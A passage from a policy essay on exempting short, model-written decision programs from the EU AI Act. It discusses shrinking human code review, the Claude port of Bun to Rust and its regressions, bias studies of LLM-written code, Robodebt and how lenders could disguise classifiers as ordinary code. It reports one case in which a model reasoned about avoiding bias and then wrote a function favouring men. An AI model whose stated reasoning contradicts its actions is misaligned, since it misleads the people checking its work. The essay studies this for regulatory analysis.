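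Formal proof can sometimes deal with larger programs. The auditor states a property, such as "the insurer never pays a claim of 500 or more without sending it to staff", and software looks for an input that breaks it or, if the property holds, can show that none exists. This is trivial for the insurer's four lines, because the instruction to pay runs only for claims below 500. But a proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. For example, proving that an insulin program never exceeds its maximum dose does not show that the maximum is safe.

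These methods also work on some machine-learning models. A neural network that used the same two banded facts as the lender's scorecard would also have just 18 input combinations, and if it were deterministic, an auditor could replay its decisions exactly. A small decision tree fitted to past loans is as easy to read as one a person wrote. These programs are easy to audit because they are small and have few inputs, so an exemption based on auditability would have to cover some machine learning and exclude a great deal of code.

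### Readable code that nobody reads

An auditor can do all this only if somebody asks her to, and evidence from software companies suggests that people review less of the code as models write more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer support software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The researchers measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

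The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and each reviewer had about twice as many to handle:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment leaves no evidence that she read the code, though she may have.

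The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is more reassuring about crashes than about decisions, because engineers reverse a change when something stops working, and a program with a cut-off that treats some applicants unfairly still works. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so its figures do not represent the average firm.

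Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors whose work showed strong signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

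In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. They said AI reviewers help with speed and quality, but those who used them did not find it any easier to keep up. The paper also gives the example of StrongDM, a company that instructs its coding agents that humans must not review the code.

A defender of the exemption can rightly reply that none of this matters for a four-line rule, which takes a minute to read. But size matters a great deal, as the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, shows. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. (Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.) The finished change added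 1,009,272 lines. A careful reviewer who read 300 lines an hour would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to read them all.

Sumner read a lot of the code himself but relied mainly on other checks. Two other copies of Claude reviewed every line and were told to find reasons it was wrong. They saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. The new version also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on some platforms.

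The Rust version passed them all, but users still encountered 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now did not. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside a check that Zig always runs. The Rust code looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from finished releases, so it removed the instruction too. A reviewer could have compared the two versions and concluded they did the same thing.

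Another regression came from a single number. The old code stored long file names in blocks of 2,048, but Claude set the block size to 64, with a comment above it explaining that this was a placeholder until a later phase of the work. The change cut the limit on stored names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects reached. Two AI reviewers and the full test suite failed to catch the problem, even though the number and its explanation were plainly visible in the code.

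Nineteen regressions in a million lines is a small number, and Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. But the port had an earlier program that defined the right answers, which most decision programs lack. A lender that asks a model for a new scorecard has nothing to compare it with.

None of this work directly measures how many faults people find when they read model-written code. That would take a controlled experiment in which researchers plant known errors in decision programs and count how many the reviewers catch.

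### Social bias in model-written decision code

Researchers have measured one kind of fault more directly by asking models to write programs that make decisions about people. For *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to help write 343 such tasks, on matters such as social benefits, university awards and licences. In one task, the model had to complete a function that decides whether someone is suitable to be a journalist. The prompt described a person by subject of study and communication skills, and by traits such as gender and religion. One answer accepted anyone who had studied journalism, except transgender people.

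The researchers tested each program on imaginary people who were identical except for one trait, and counted the program as biased if its answer changed. Depending on which of four models wrote them, 28% to 61% of the programs that ran were biased on at least one trait. The models are old (GPT-3.5 had the highest rate), and the traits include education and employment status, which EU equality law does not generally protect. The rates were 4% to 19% for race alone and 5% to 21% for gender.

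Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, tested nine smaller open models, some of them more recent. The models wrote functions that score job applicants, prospective students and patients waiting for treatment. Each prompt included an unbiased example and a list of available facts, with race and gender among them, and did not mention fairness. A program counted as biased if it gave different groups different points:

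| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 42% | 25% |
| College admission | 64% | 37% |
| Medical treatment | 81% | 54% |
| Average | 64% | 40% |

Part of the improvement from reasoning may not be real. For three of the models whose bias fell most, code quality also fell sharply. Llama2-13B's bias rate, for example, fell from 80% to 18%, but its score on a standard check for errors and style fell from 0.80 to 0.27. The researchers detected bias by looking for lines that add or subtract points for a trait, so a program too broken to contain such a line would count as fair.

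Asking models to be fair is no more dependable. When Rabbi and colleagues told four models to think step by step and consider each condition carefully "to ensure fairness", GPT-3.5's rate rose from 61% to 73%, another model also got much worse, and the other two hardly changed.

Lending programs have had less attention. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, 2026) includes a test of functions that GPT-4o and Gemini wrote to judge credit risk from facts such as age, sex, housing and savings. The researchers ran each function on a set of real records, changed one protected trait in every record and ran it again. Bias remained common even after they tried four ways of reducing it. They classed a function as biased only if the change altered the result for at least about 10% of people, and they acknowledge that no theory determines this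 threshold. A lender should not copy the threshold, because a program that treated men and women differently in 9% of cases would pass despite discriminating by sex.

All these prompts included the sensitive traits. A lender whose form doesn't ask about race will not get a program that subtracts points for it, so the rates probably overstate how often such rules affect real applicants.

The experiments also support an exemption in one respect, because a line that gives extra points to men is about as easy to find as any fault in a program. In Du, Huang and colleagues' *FairCoder* (2025), from which Sun and colleagues took their tasks, software that searched for such lines matched human judges' findings 96% of the time. An auditor who read the code would probably catch most bias of this kind, which would be much harder to locate inside a neural network.

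But she would have to read the code itself, not the model's account of it. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model generated reasoning that it should be cautious about bias and not disadvantage certain groups, then wrote a function that gave an extra point to applicants who were male or belonged to a minority.

### What the code cannot show

A program can also discriminate through a proxy, as the delivery firm's rule about Friday evenings could. Suppose an employer's program contains this rule:

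```
if months_since_last_job > 12:
    score = score - 10
```

The program never reads the applicant's sex, so changing it in a test leaves the score the same, and the rule passes every check described so far. But suppose 30% of the women who apply have been out of work for more than a year, often to look after children, compared with 10% of the men. Women then lose the 10 points three times as often. An auditor can't learn this from the code, however short, because it depends on the applicants' work histories.

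Du and colleagues found similar rules when they tested 11 models, including GPT-4o. The functions showed relatively little bias on gender and race, which researchers have studied for years. In college admissions, however, most models favoured applicants whose parents had a high income or a doctorate. Neither is a protected trait in most discrimination law, but both may differ greatly between ethnic groups.

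To find such effects, the employer needs to know which applicants belong to which group. It may not have asked them, and the GDPR restricts the use of data such as ethnic origin and health. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data, within limits, to look for bias. Exempting readable code from the Act altogether could remove this permission from the providers who most need to test their programs.

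The code also doesn't show why the employer chose 12 months, or a deduction of 10 points rather than 2. If the employer has to justify the rule under equality law, it will need evidence that people with long gaps do the job less well, and the code doesn't contain that evidence.

### Robodebt, a simple rule that harmed many people

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt shows how much harm a simple rule can do. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare payments. Their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, usually a whole year. If someone did not supply payslips, the system spread the annual figure evenly:

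$$\text{assumed fortnightly income} = \frac{\text{annual income}}{26}$$

Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Under simplified rules, the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. She earns nothing while unemployed, so she is entitled to the full 600. But the formula averages her annual income of 26,000 dollars over the whole year, giving 1,000 a fortnight, which cuts her entitlement to 150. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid 450 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and issues a demand for 5,850 dollars that she does not owe.

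People wrote this rule, it has no learned component, and anyone who can divide can check it. The government nevertheless used it to claim about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people. In November 2019, it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In July 2023, the royal commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

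The flaw was visible before the scheme began. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But the public cannot always see a rule that officials can read. The people who received the demands often did not know how the system had calculated the debt, and they had to find old payslips to disprove it.

One lesson is that the law should regulate automated decisions whatever technique produces them. The royal commission's proposals for automation in government services would apply whether or not a system contains AI. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework in which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain the process in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and bias.

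The other lesson is that Australia needed to enforce the law it already had. Averaging was unlawful from the start, and members of an administrative tribunal began ruling against such debts in 2017. The government did not appeal, the rulings stayed unpublished, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Officials willing to disregard legal advice might well have completed an AI risk assessment and continued the scheme anyway.

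Both lessons are sound but incomplete. Existing law gave people a remedy only after they had received a demand, and many paid because they could not prove it wrong. An independent reviewer checking the program before launch would have had to explain why dividing by 26 gave the right answer for someone with irregular work. Robodebt suggests that such a check is worth having even when the rule is a single line.

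The case counts against exempting readable code, but also against the AI Act's present boundary. The Act would treat the same scheme in Europe as ordinary software because people defined the averaging rule.

### An exemption with conditions

A more careful proposal would exempt readable code only if it is short, someone has audited it, and its owner has published the tests. Each condition addresses part of the evidence above but is harder to write into law than it looks.

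Counting lines would be a poor way to limit size. A neural network with 193 fitted numbers can fit on one very long line. Twenty separate yes-or-no checks take about forty lines and create

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

possible routes through the program, while a table with 100 entries may take more lines and be far easier to understand. A better limit would concern what the auditor can establish. For example, the law could require either an additive score or few enough combinations for her to test them all. The lender's scorecard would qualify on both grounds and Bun on neither.

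The audit would need more than a signature. The auditor should come from outside the team that produced the program, and she should record the reason for each number or note that nobody could give one. A coding agent could write an audit report as easily as the empty compliance paperwork Kemper warns about, so an authority needs a way to tell whether anyone carried out the audit.

One way is to plant errors. Suppose the authority gives an auditor a copy of the program with ten deliberate faults, and she finds eight of them along with four real ones. If the real faults are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, she has found roughly 80% of them, so the program probably had

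$$\frac{4}{0.8} = 5$$

real faults to begin with, and one remains. With such small numbers this is only a rough estimate. It would still reveal an auditor who approved the program without reading it, since she would find none of the ten.

Published tests would help outsiders only if they covered more than the cases the developer had in mind. They should include incomplete forms, values on either side of each cut-off, and results for different groups of real applicants. The tests should not all come from the model that generated the program. Du and colleagues found more bias when models wrote test cases than when they wrote functions. When asked to invent a patient at high risk of HIV, for instance, the models often described a Black man.

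Publication can also defeat the purpose of a rule. If the lender published every test of its scorecard, applicants with an income of 6,000 would learn that they could gain 2 points by leaving the box empty. That is a good reason for the lender to correct the scorecard, but a fraud-detection program might have to keep some of its rules secret even when they are sound. In such cases, the authority could receive the full tests and the public could see a summary.

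A lender that met all these conditions would already have done much of what the Act requires for risk management, testing and the technical file. The exemption would save it relatively little, mainly the formal quality system, the conformity assessment and some of the paperwork. In a few cases it would save nothing, because the Act already excludes programs whose rules a person defined, and an auditor who worked out her own reason for every factor and number might turn the program into one of these.

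The evidence therefore supports lighter duties for short programs more than a full exemption. The lender could submit its complete table and test results in place of a long technical description. It should still register the scorecard, assess its effects on applicants and explain refusals, because those duties depend on how the decision affects people, not on how hard the program is to understand. A small model fitted to data could qualify for the same lighter duties if it passed the same audit, though its provider would also have to account for the data.

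Any such exemption would have to apply to one exact version of the program. When a single number in Bun changed from 2,048 to 64, an auditor who had approved the old file would have had to check the new one before vouching for it.

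## Keeping code generation from becoming a way around the rules

Lighter duties for short programs would encourage firms to choose code they can check. They would also tempt lenders to disguise a trained classifier, a model that sorts applicants into good and bad risks, as ordinary software. The lender could have a language model write a program that gives the same answers as the classifier, then switch the classifier off and claim to be using ordinary software. Applicants would get the same decisions as before, but without the Act's protection.

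*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls such conduct "avoision", a term legal scholars use for behaviour between avoidance and evasion. Avoision defeats the purpose of a law without clearly breaking it. The paper describes three tiers of avoision under the AI Act, the first of which concerns the Act's scope. Meinel, Baum and colleagues warn in *What are AI systems?* (2026) that excluding rule-based systems could let firms exploit the boundary, especially when the rules include results from statistics or machine learning.

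### Copying a trained model into code

To copy a classifier, a developer runs it on many applicants, real or invented, and records its answers. A tree-building algorithm or a language model then looks for rules that reproduce those answers. The developer tests the rules on other applicants and measures how often the copy and the original agree, which researchers call the copy's *fidelity*. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which measures how often predictions turn out to be right.

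Researchers made such copies long before language models could write programs. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) trained neural networks on four problems, one of them diagnosing heart disease, and built decision trees from the networks' answers. The trees agreed with the networks on roughly 86% to 96% of test cases. They were about one to three percentage points less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than trees that standard algorithms fitted directly to the same data. The trees had therefore picked up something the networks had learned, which is a good reason to treat case D, the scorecard that imitates a classifier, as an AI system.

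High fidelity can be less impressive than it sounds. If the lender's classifier approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, a program that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90%. A better copy might reach 97%, but the 30 applicants it treats differently could all be people who left their income blank. An authority would need to know which applicants get a different result, as well as how many.

Copying can improve safety. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) turned a neural network that played a simplified version of Pong into a decision tree that played equally well. They then proved that the tree never loses, which is much harder to prove for a network.

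The lender gets a similar benefit only if it reads the copy and corrects the problems it finds. Suppose its classifier approves people who leave their income blank and refuses people who state an income of 6,000. A faithful copy does the same. Correcting this makes the copy less faithful but improves the lending. If the lender installs the copy without reading it, applicants gain repeatable decisions and perhaps clearer explanations, but any unfairness in the classifier remains. A lender that advertises 99% fidelity also shows that it has kept nearly all the decisions that the Act used to regulate.

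If inference in the building phase is enough, this substitution does not take the lender outside the Act. But the lender could have a credit officer copy the tree's rules into the lending manual, then have another developer ask a model to turn the manual into code. Anyone who saw only the manual and the last prompt would mistake the program for case A, in which the officer wrote the rules herself. Poretschkin and Naeven would examine the whole workflow, but an authority can do that only if it has access to the earlier steps.

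### Finding a program that nobody declared

A firm that decides its program is not an AI system doesn't register it or prepare a technical file, and the code carries no mark showing that a model wrote it. An investigator can learn little from the program itself, since a scorecard of a few numbers has hardly any style from which to guess its author. Even a mark or other proof that a model wrote the file would not show whose rules it contains.

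Some firms will misclassify their systems without meaning to. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) had 78 employees of a large industrial company classify their own systems with a questionnaire. The researchers watched 11 of them and found that they often struggled to tell whether the Act's definition covered their system, although the data were collected before the European Commission published its guidelines on the definition. One question asked whether the system "infers responses rather than following only fixed rules". Two legal experts had checked the questionnaire, but a lender with a copied classifier could truthfully say that its program follows only fixed rules, and the questionnaire would then put the program outside the Act.

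The Act's strongest powers to demand evidence assume that the authority is dealing with a high-risk AI system:

| Provision | What it allows | Difficulty with an undeclared program |
|---|---|---|
| Article 21 | An authority can demand documents that show compliance | Applies to providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Article 74(12) | It can see documentation and the data used in development | The firm may have kept neither |
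| Article 74(13) | It can see source code if other checks are not enough | The code doesn't show where the rules came from |
| Article 80 | It can challenge a provider's claim that a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk | The provider must already accept that it has an AI system |

Article 80 comes closest to what an authority needs, because it lets the authority fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the high-risk requirements. The Act has no matching procedure for a firm that denies having an AI system at all.

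The authority would have to rely on its general powers under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, which the AI Act extends to AI systems. It can open an investigation on its own initiative, demand technical information and inspect premises. It should be able to use these powers before proving that the program is an AI system, since it may need the firm's documents to prove that. The lender could object that the powers don't cover ordinary software, but they would be of little use for checking compliance if the firm decided when they applied. Similarly, a manufacturer can't keep inspectors away from a doll by declaring that it is not a toy. No court appears to have ruled on the point for AI. If the firm answers a request with false or misleading information, Article 99 allows a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover.

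The authority must first have a reason to investigate. Anyone can complain to it under Article 85, but a refused applicant will rarely know how the lender made its scorecard. The developers will, and EU whistleblower law protects them if they report a breach. A data protection authority can also demand information about the scorecard under the GDPR, whether or not it is AI. Banks are easier to catch than most employers, because the financial supervisor normally enforces the Act's high-risk rules for their lending systems and may already be examining their credit models.

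An investigator who suspects a copied classifier can compare the new program's decisions with those in old loan files. Agreement on odd cases is much better evidence of copying than agreement on easy ones, since any sensible program would refuse someone with no income and many missed payments. If both the old decisions and the new program favour applicants who leave their income blank, the lender should be able to explain why an officer would have chosen that rule independently. The match might have an innocent explanation, such as an old lending policy that shaped both.

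### Four ways to define an AI system

Lawmakers could base the definition on how a program works when it runs, where its rules came from, what it decides, or a score on several factors. The differences between these options show up in the five versions of the lending program: the officer's own rules (A), a model's rules (B), a search on past loans (C), a copied classifier (D) and a model that judges every application (E).

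What counts as a mistake for each option depends on the standard used, and two are plausible. The Act should cover B to E but not A if the standard is Recital 12, which excludes rules defined solely by people. It should cover all five if the standard is the effect on applicants, because they all make the same decisions.

| What the definition depends on | What it covers | Mistakes by the standard of Recital 12 | Mistakes by the effect on applicants |
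|---|---|---|---|
| How the program runs | E | Omits B, C and D | Omits A, B, C and D |
| How its rules came about | B, C, D and E | None | Omits A |
| What it decides | All five | Includes A | None |
| Several graded factors | C, D and E, possibly B | None, or omits B | Omits A, and possibly B |

The second and third options each score perfectly on the measure that shares their main idea, so the counts don't help in choosing between them. The first option does worst on both measures, which counts against it.

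A test based on how a program runs is attractive because an authority can apply it by examining the program, without finding old prompts or asking who approved a number. But ignoring the program's origins also makes the test easy to avoid, since a lender only has to copy its classifier into code. The GDPR would still protect applicants on refusals and explanations, but it doesn't clearly require the lender to test the whole scorecard before release. "How it runs" is also difficult to define, because a trained neural network can run as a fixed C file.

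Meinel and colleagues suggest "limited controllability" as a better indicator than technical complexity. Whether copied code has limited controllability depends on what control means. The lender can edit every number in the copied scorecard, so in one sense it has full control. If control also requires understanding why the numbers are there, the lender has much less, and cases C and D could fall within the definition.

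A definition based on where the rules came from treats copied code correctly but is hard to enforce, because the firm holds the evidence and has a reason not to keep it. Lawmakers could require anyone who uses a program for a purpose on the high-risk list to record who chose its rules and thresholds. If the record were missing, the authority could presume that the program was an AI system until the firm showed otherwise. An office using a benefits calculator from the 1990s could rebut that presumption by citing the statute that set the limits. A firm could still falsify the record, but it would no longer benefit from losing the chat history.

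A definition based on what a system decides avoids the problem of proof. Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, recommends a broad, clear definition that focuses on systems that make predictions, recommendations and decisions. The policy group CAIDP Europe proposed wording that drops "infers" and refers to a machine-based system that produces such outputs. *Defining AI systems*, a set of slides from the legal research project COHUBICOL, argues that the law should start from the impact on people and from who needs protection against what.

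Such a definition would cover too much other software. When the 2021 draft still listed logic-based and statistical techniques, the Center for Data Innovation asked in *More Than Meets the AI* (2021) what software isn't ultimately based on logic or knowledge, and warned that even a program using basic linear regression would qualify as AI. Ebers (2024), who supports risk-based regulation, also counts an overly broad definition of AI among the Act's departures from that principle.

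A supporter can reply that billing scripts would still fall outside the high-risk list. But a benefits calculator that only applies limits set by statute could become high-risk, and so could a simple program that an employer wrote years ago to rank applicants. Some of these programs deserve a check before use, as Robodebt did, but few need every duty that lawmakers designed for AI. Colorado's law covers such programs too, but its duties are easier to apply to old software than the EU's conformity assessment.

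### Scoring a system on three factors

Under the fourth option, software can resemble AI to different degrees. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, and Bernhard Nessler, an AI researcher, drafted it for the European Law Institute, which sent it to the Commission in December 2024, according to the institute's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024). The institute's account of its webinar describes three factors: the data or domain-specific knowledge that went into development (Factor I), the know-how created during operation (Factor II), and the formal indeterminacy of the outputs (Factor III).

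Wendehorst and Nessler wanted to separate complex AI from simpler tools such as spelling and grammar checkers, which they thought the Commission's guidelines could misclassify.

For the third factor, Groß (2025), in *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)*, a lawyer's summary of the approach, asks both whether there is room for discretion about the right result and whether the same input can produce different outputs. His example of discretion is an automated credit rating, while a tax calculator has none. The lending program therefore has some indeterminacy in all five cases, even though the fixed versions always give the same applicant the same answer.

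The webinar account gives no pass mark. For illustration, suppose an authority awards 0 to 2 points for each factor and treats a system with at least 3 points as AI:

| Case | Factor I | Factor II | Factor III | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Officer's rules | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B. Model's rules | 0 or 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 or 3 |
| C. Search | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D. Copied classifier | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E. Model decides | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

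The officer gets a point because her experience is domain-specific knowledge. Case B's score, like that of the insurer's program, depends on whether the language model's training text counts. If it doesn't count, the model's guess scores lower than the officer's considered table, so no pass mark can include B while leaving out A. Raising the pass mark to 4 would include only case E, as would a definition based on how the program runs.

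Two careful authorities could therefore classify the same program differently. Wendehorst and Nessler could fairly reply that the Commission's current approach already requires judgment in each case, and that naming the factors at least shows where two authorities disagree. Official scores for common examples would make the results more consistent. Adding factors might not help, because each one gives a firm and an authority another point to dispute. Tomic and Stimac (2025), for example, propose a framework with three components and nine sub-components.

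Of the four options, the best fit for the Act is probably a definition based on where the rules came from, combined with a duty to keep records. It would prevent the simplest form of copying without applying every high-risk duty to ordinary software. It would still not cover the officer's scorecard, so lawmakers who wanted that tested before release would need a separate, lighter rule for automated decisions.

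### What the 2026 amendments left unchanged

Lawmakers have adopted none of these options. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) mentions "scope clarifications", but these did not alter the definition. Fazlioglu (2026) writes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach remain intact.

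As far as the public record shows, the Commission has not announced a date for revising its guidelines on the definition. Its new 2026 drafts covered high-risk classification and transparency, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission may update the definition guidelines in response to practical experience, national interpretations or rulings by the Court of Justice.

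The Commission could add a copied classifier to the examples in its guidelines more quickly than lawmakers could amend the Act. But this would conflict with Boone's condition that nobody should be able to modify the definition outside the EU's legislative process. A lender could also challenge the new example in court, because the guidelines cannot extend the scope of Article 3(1).
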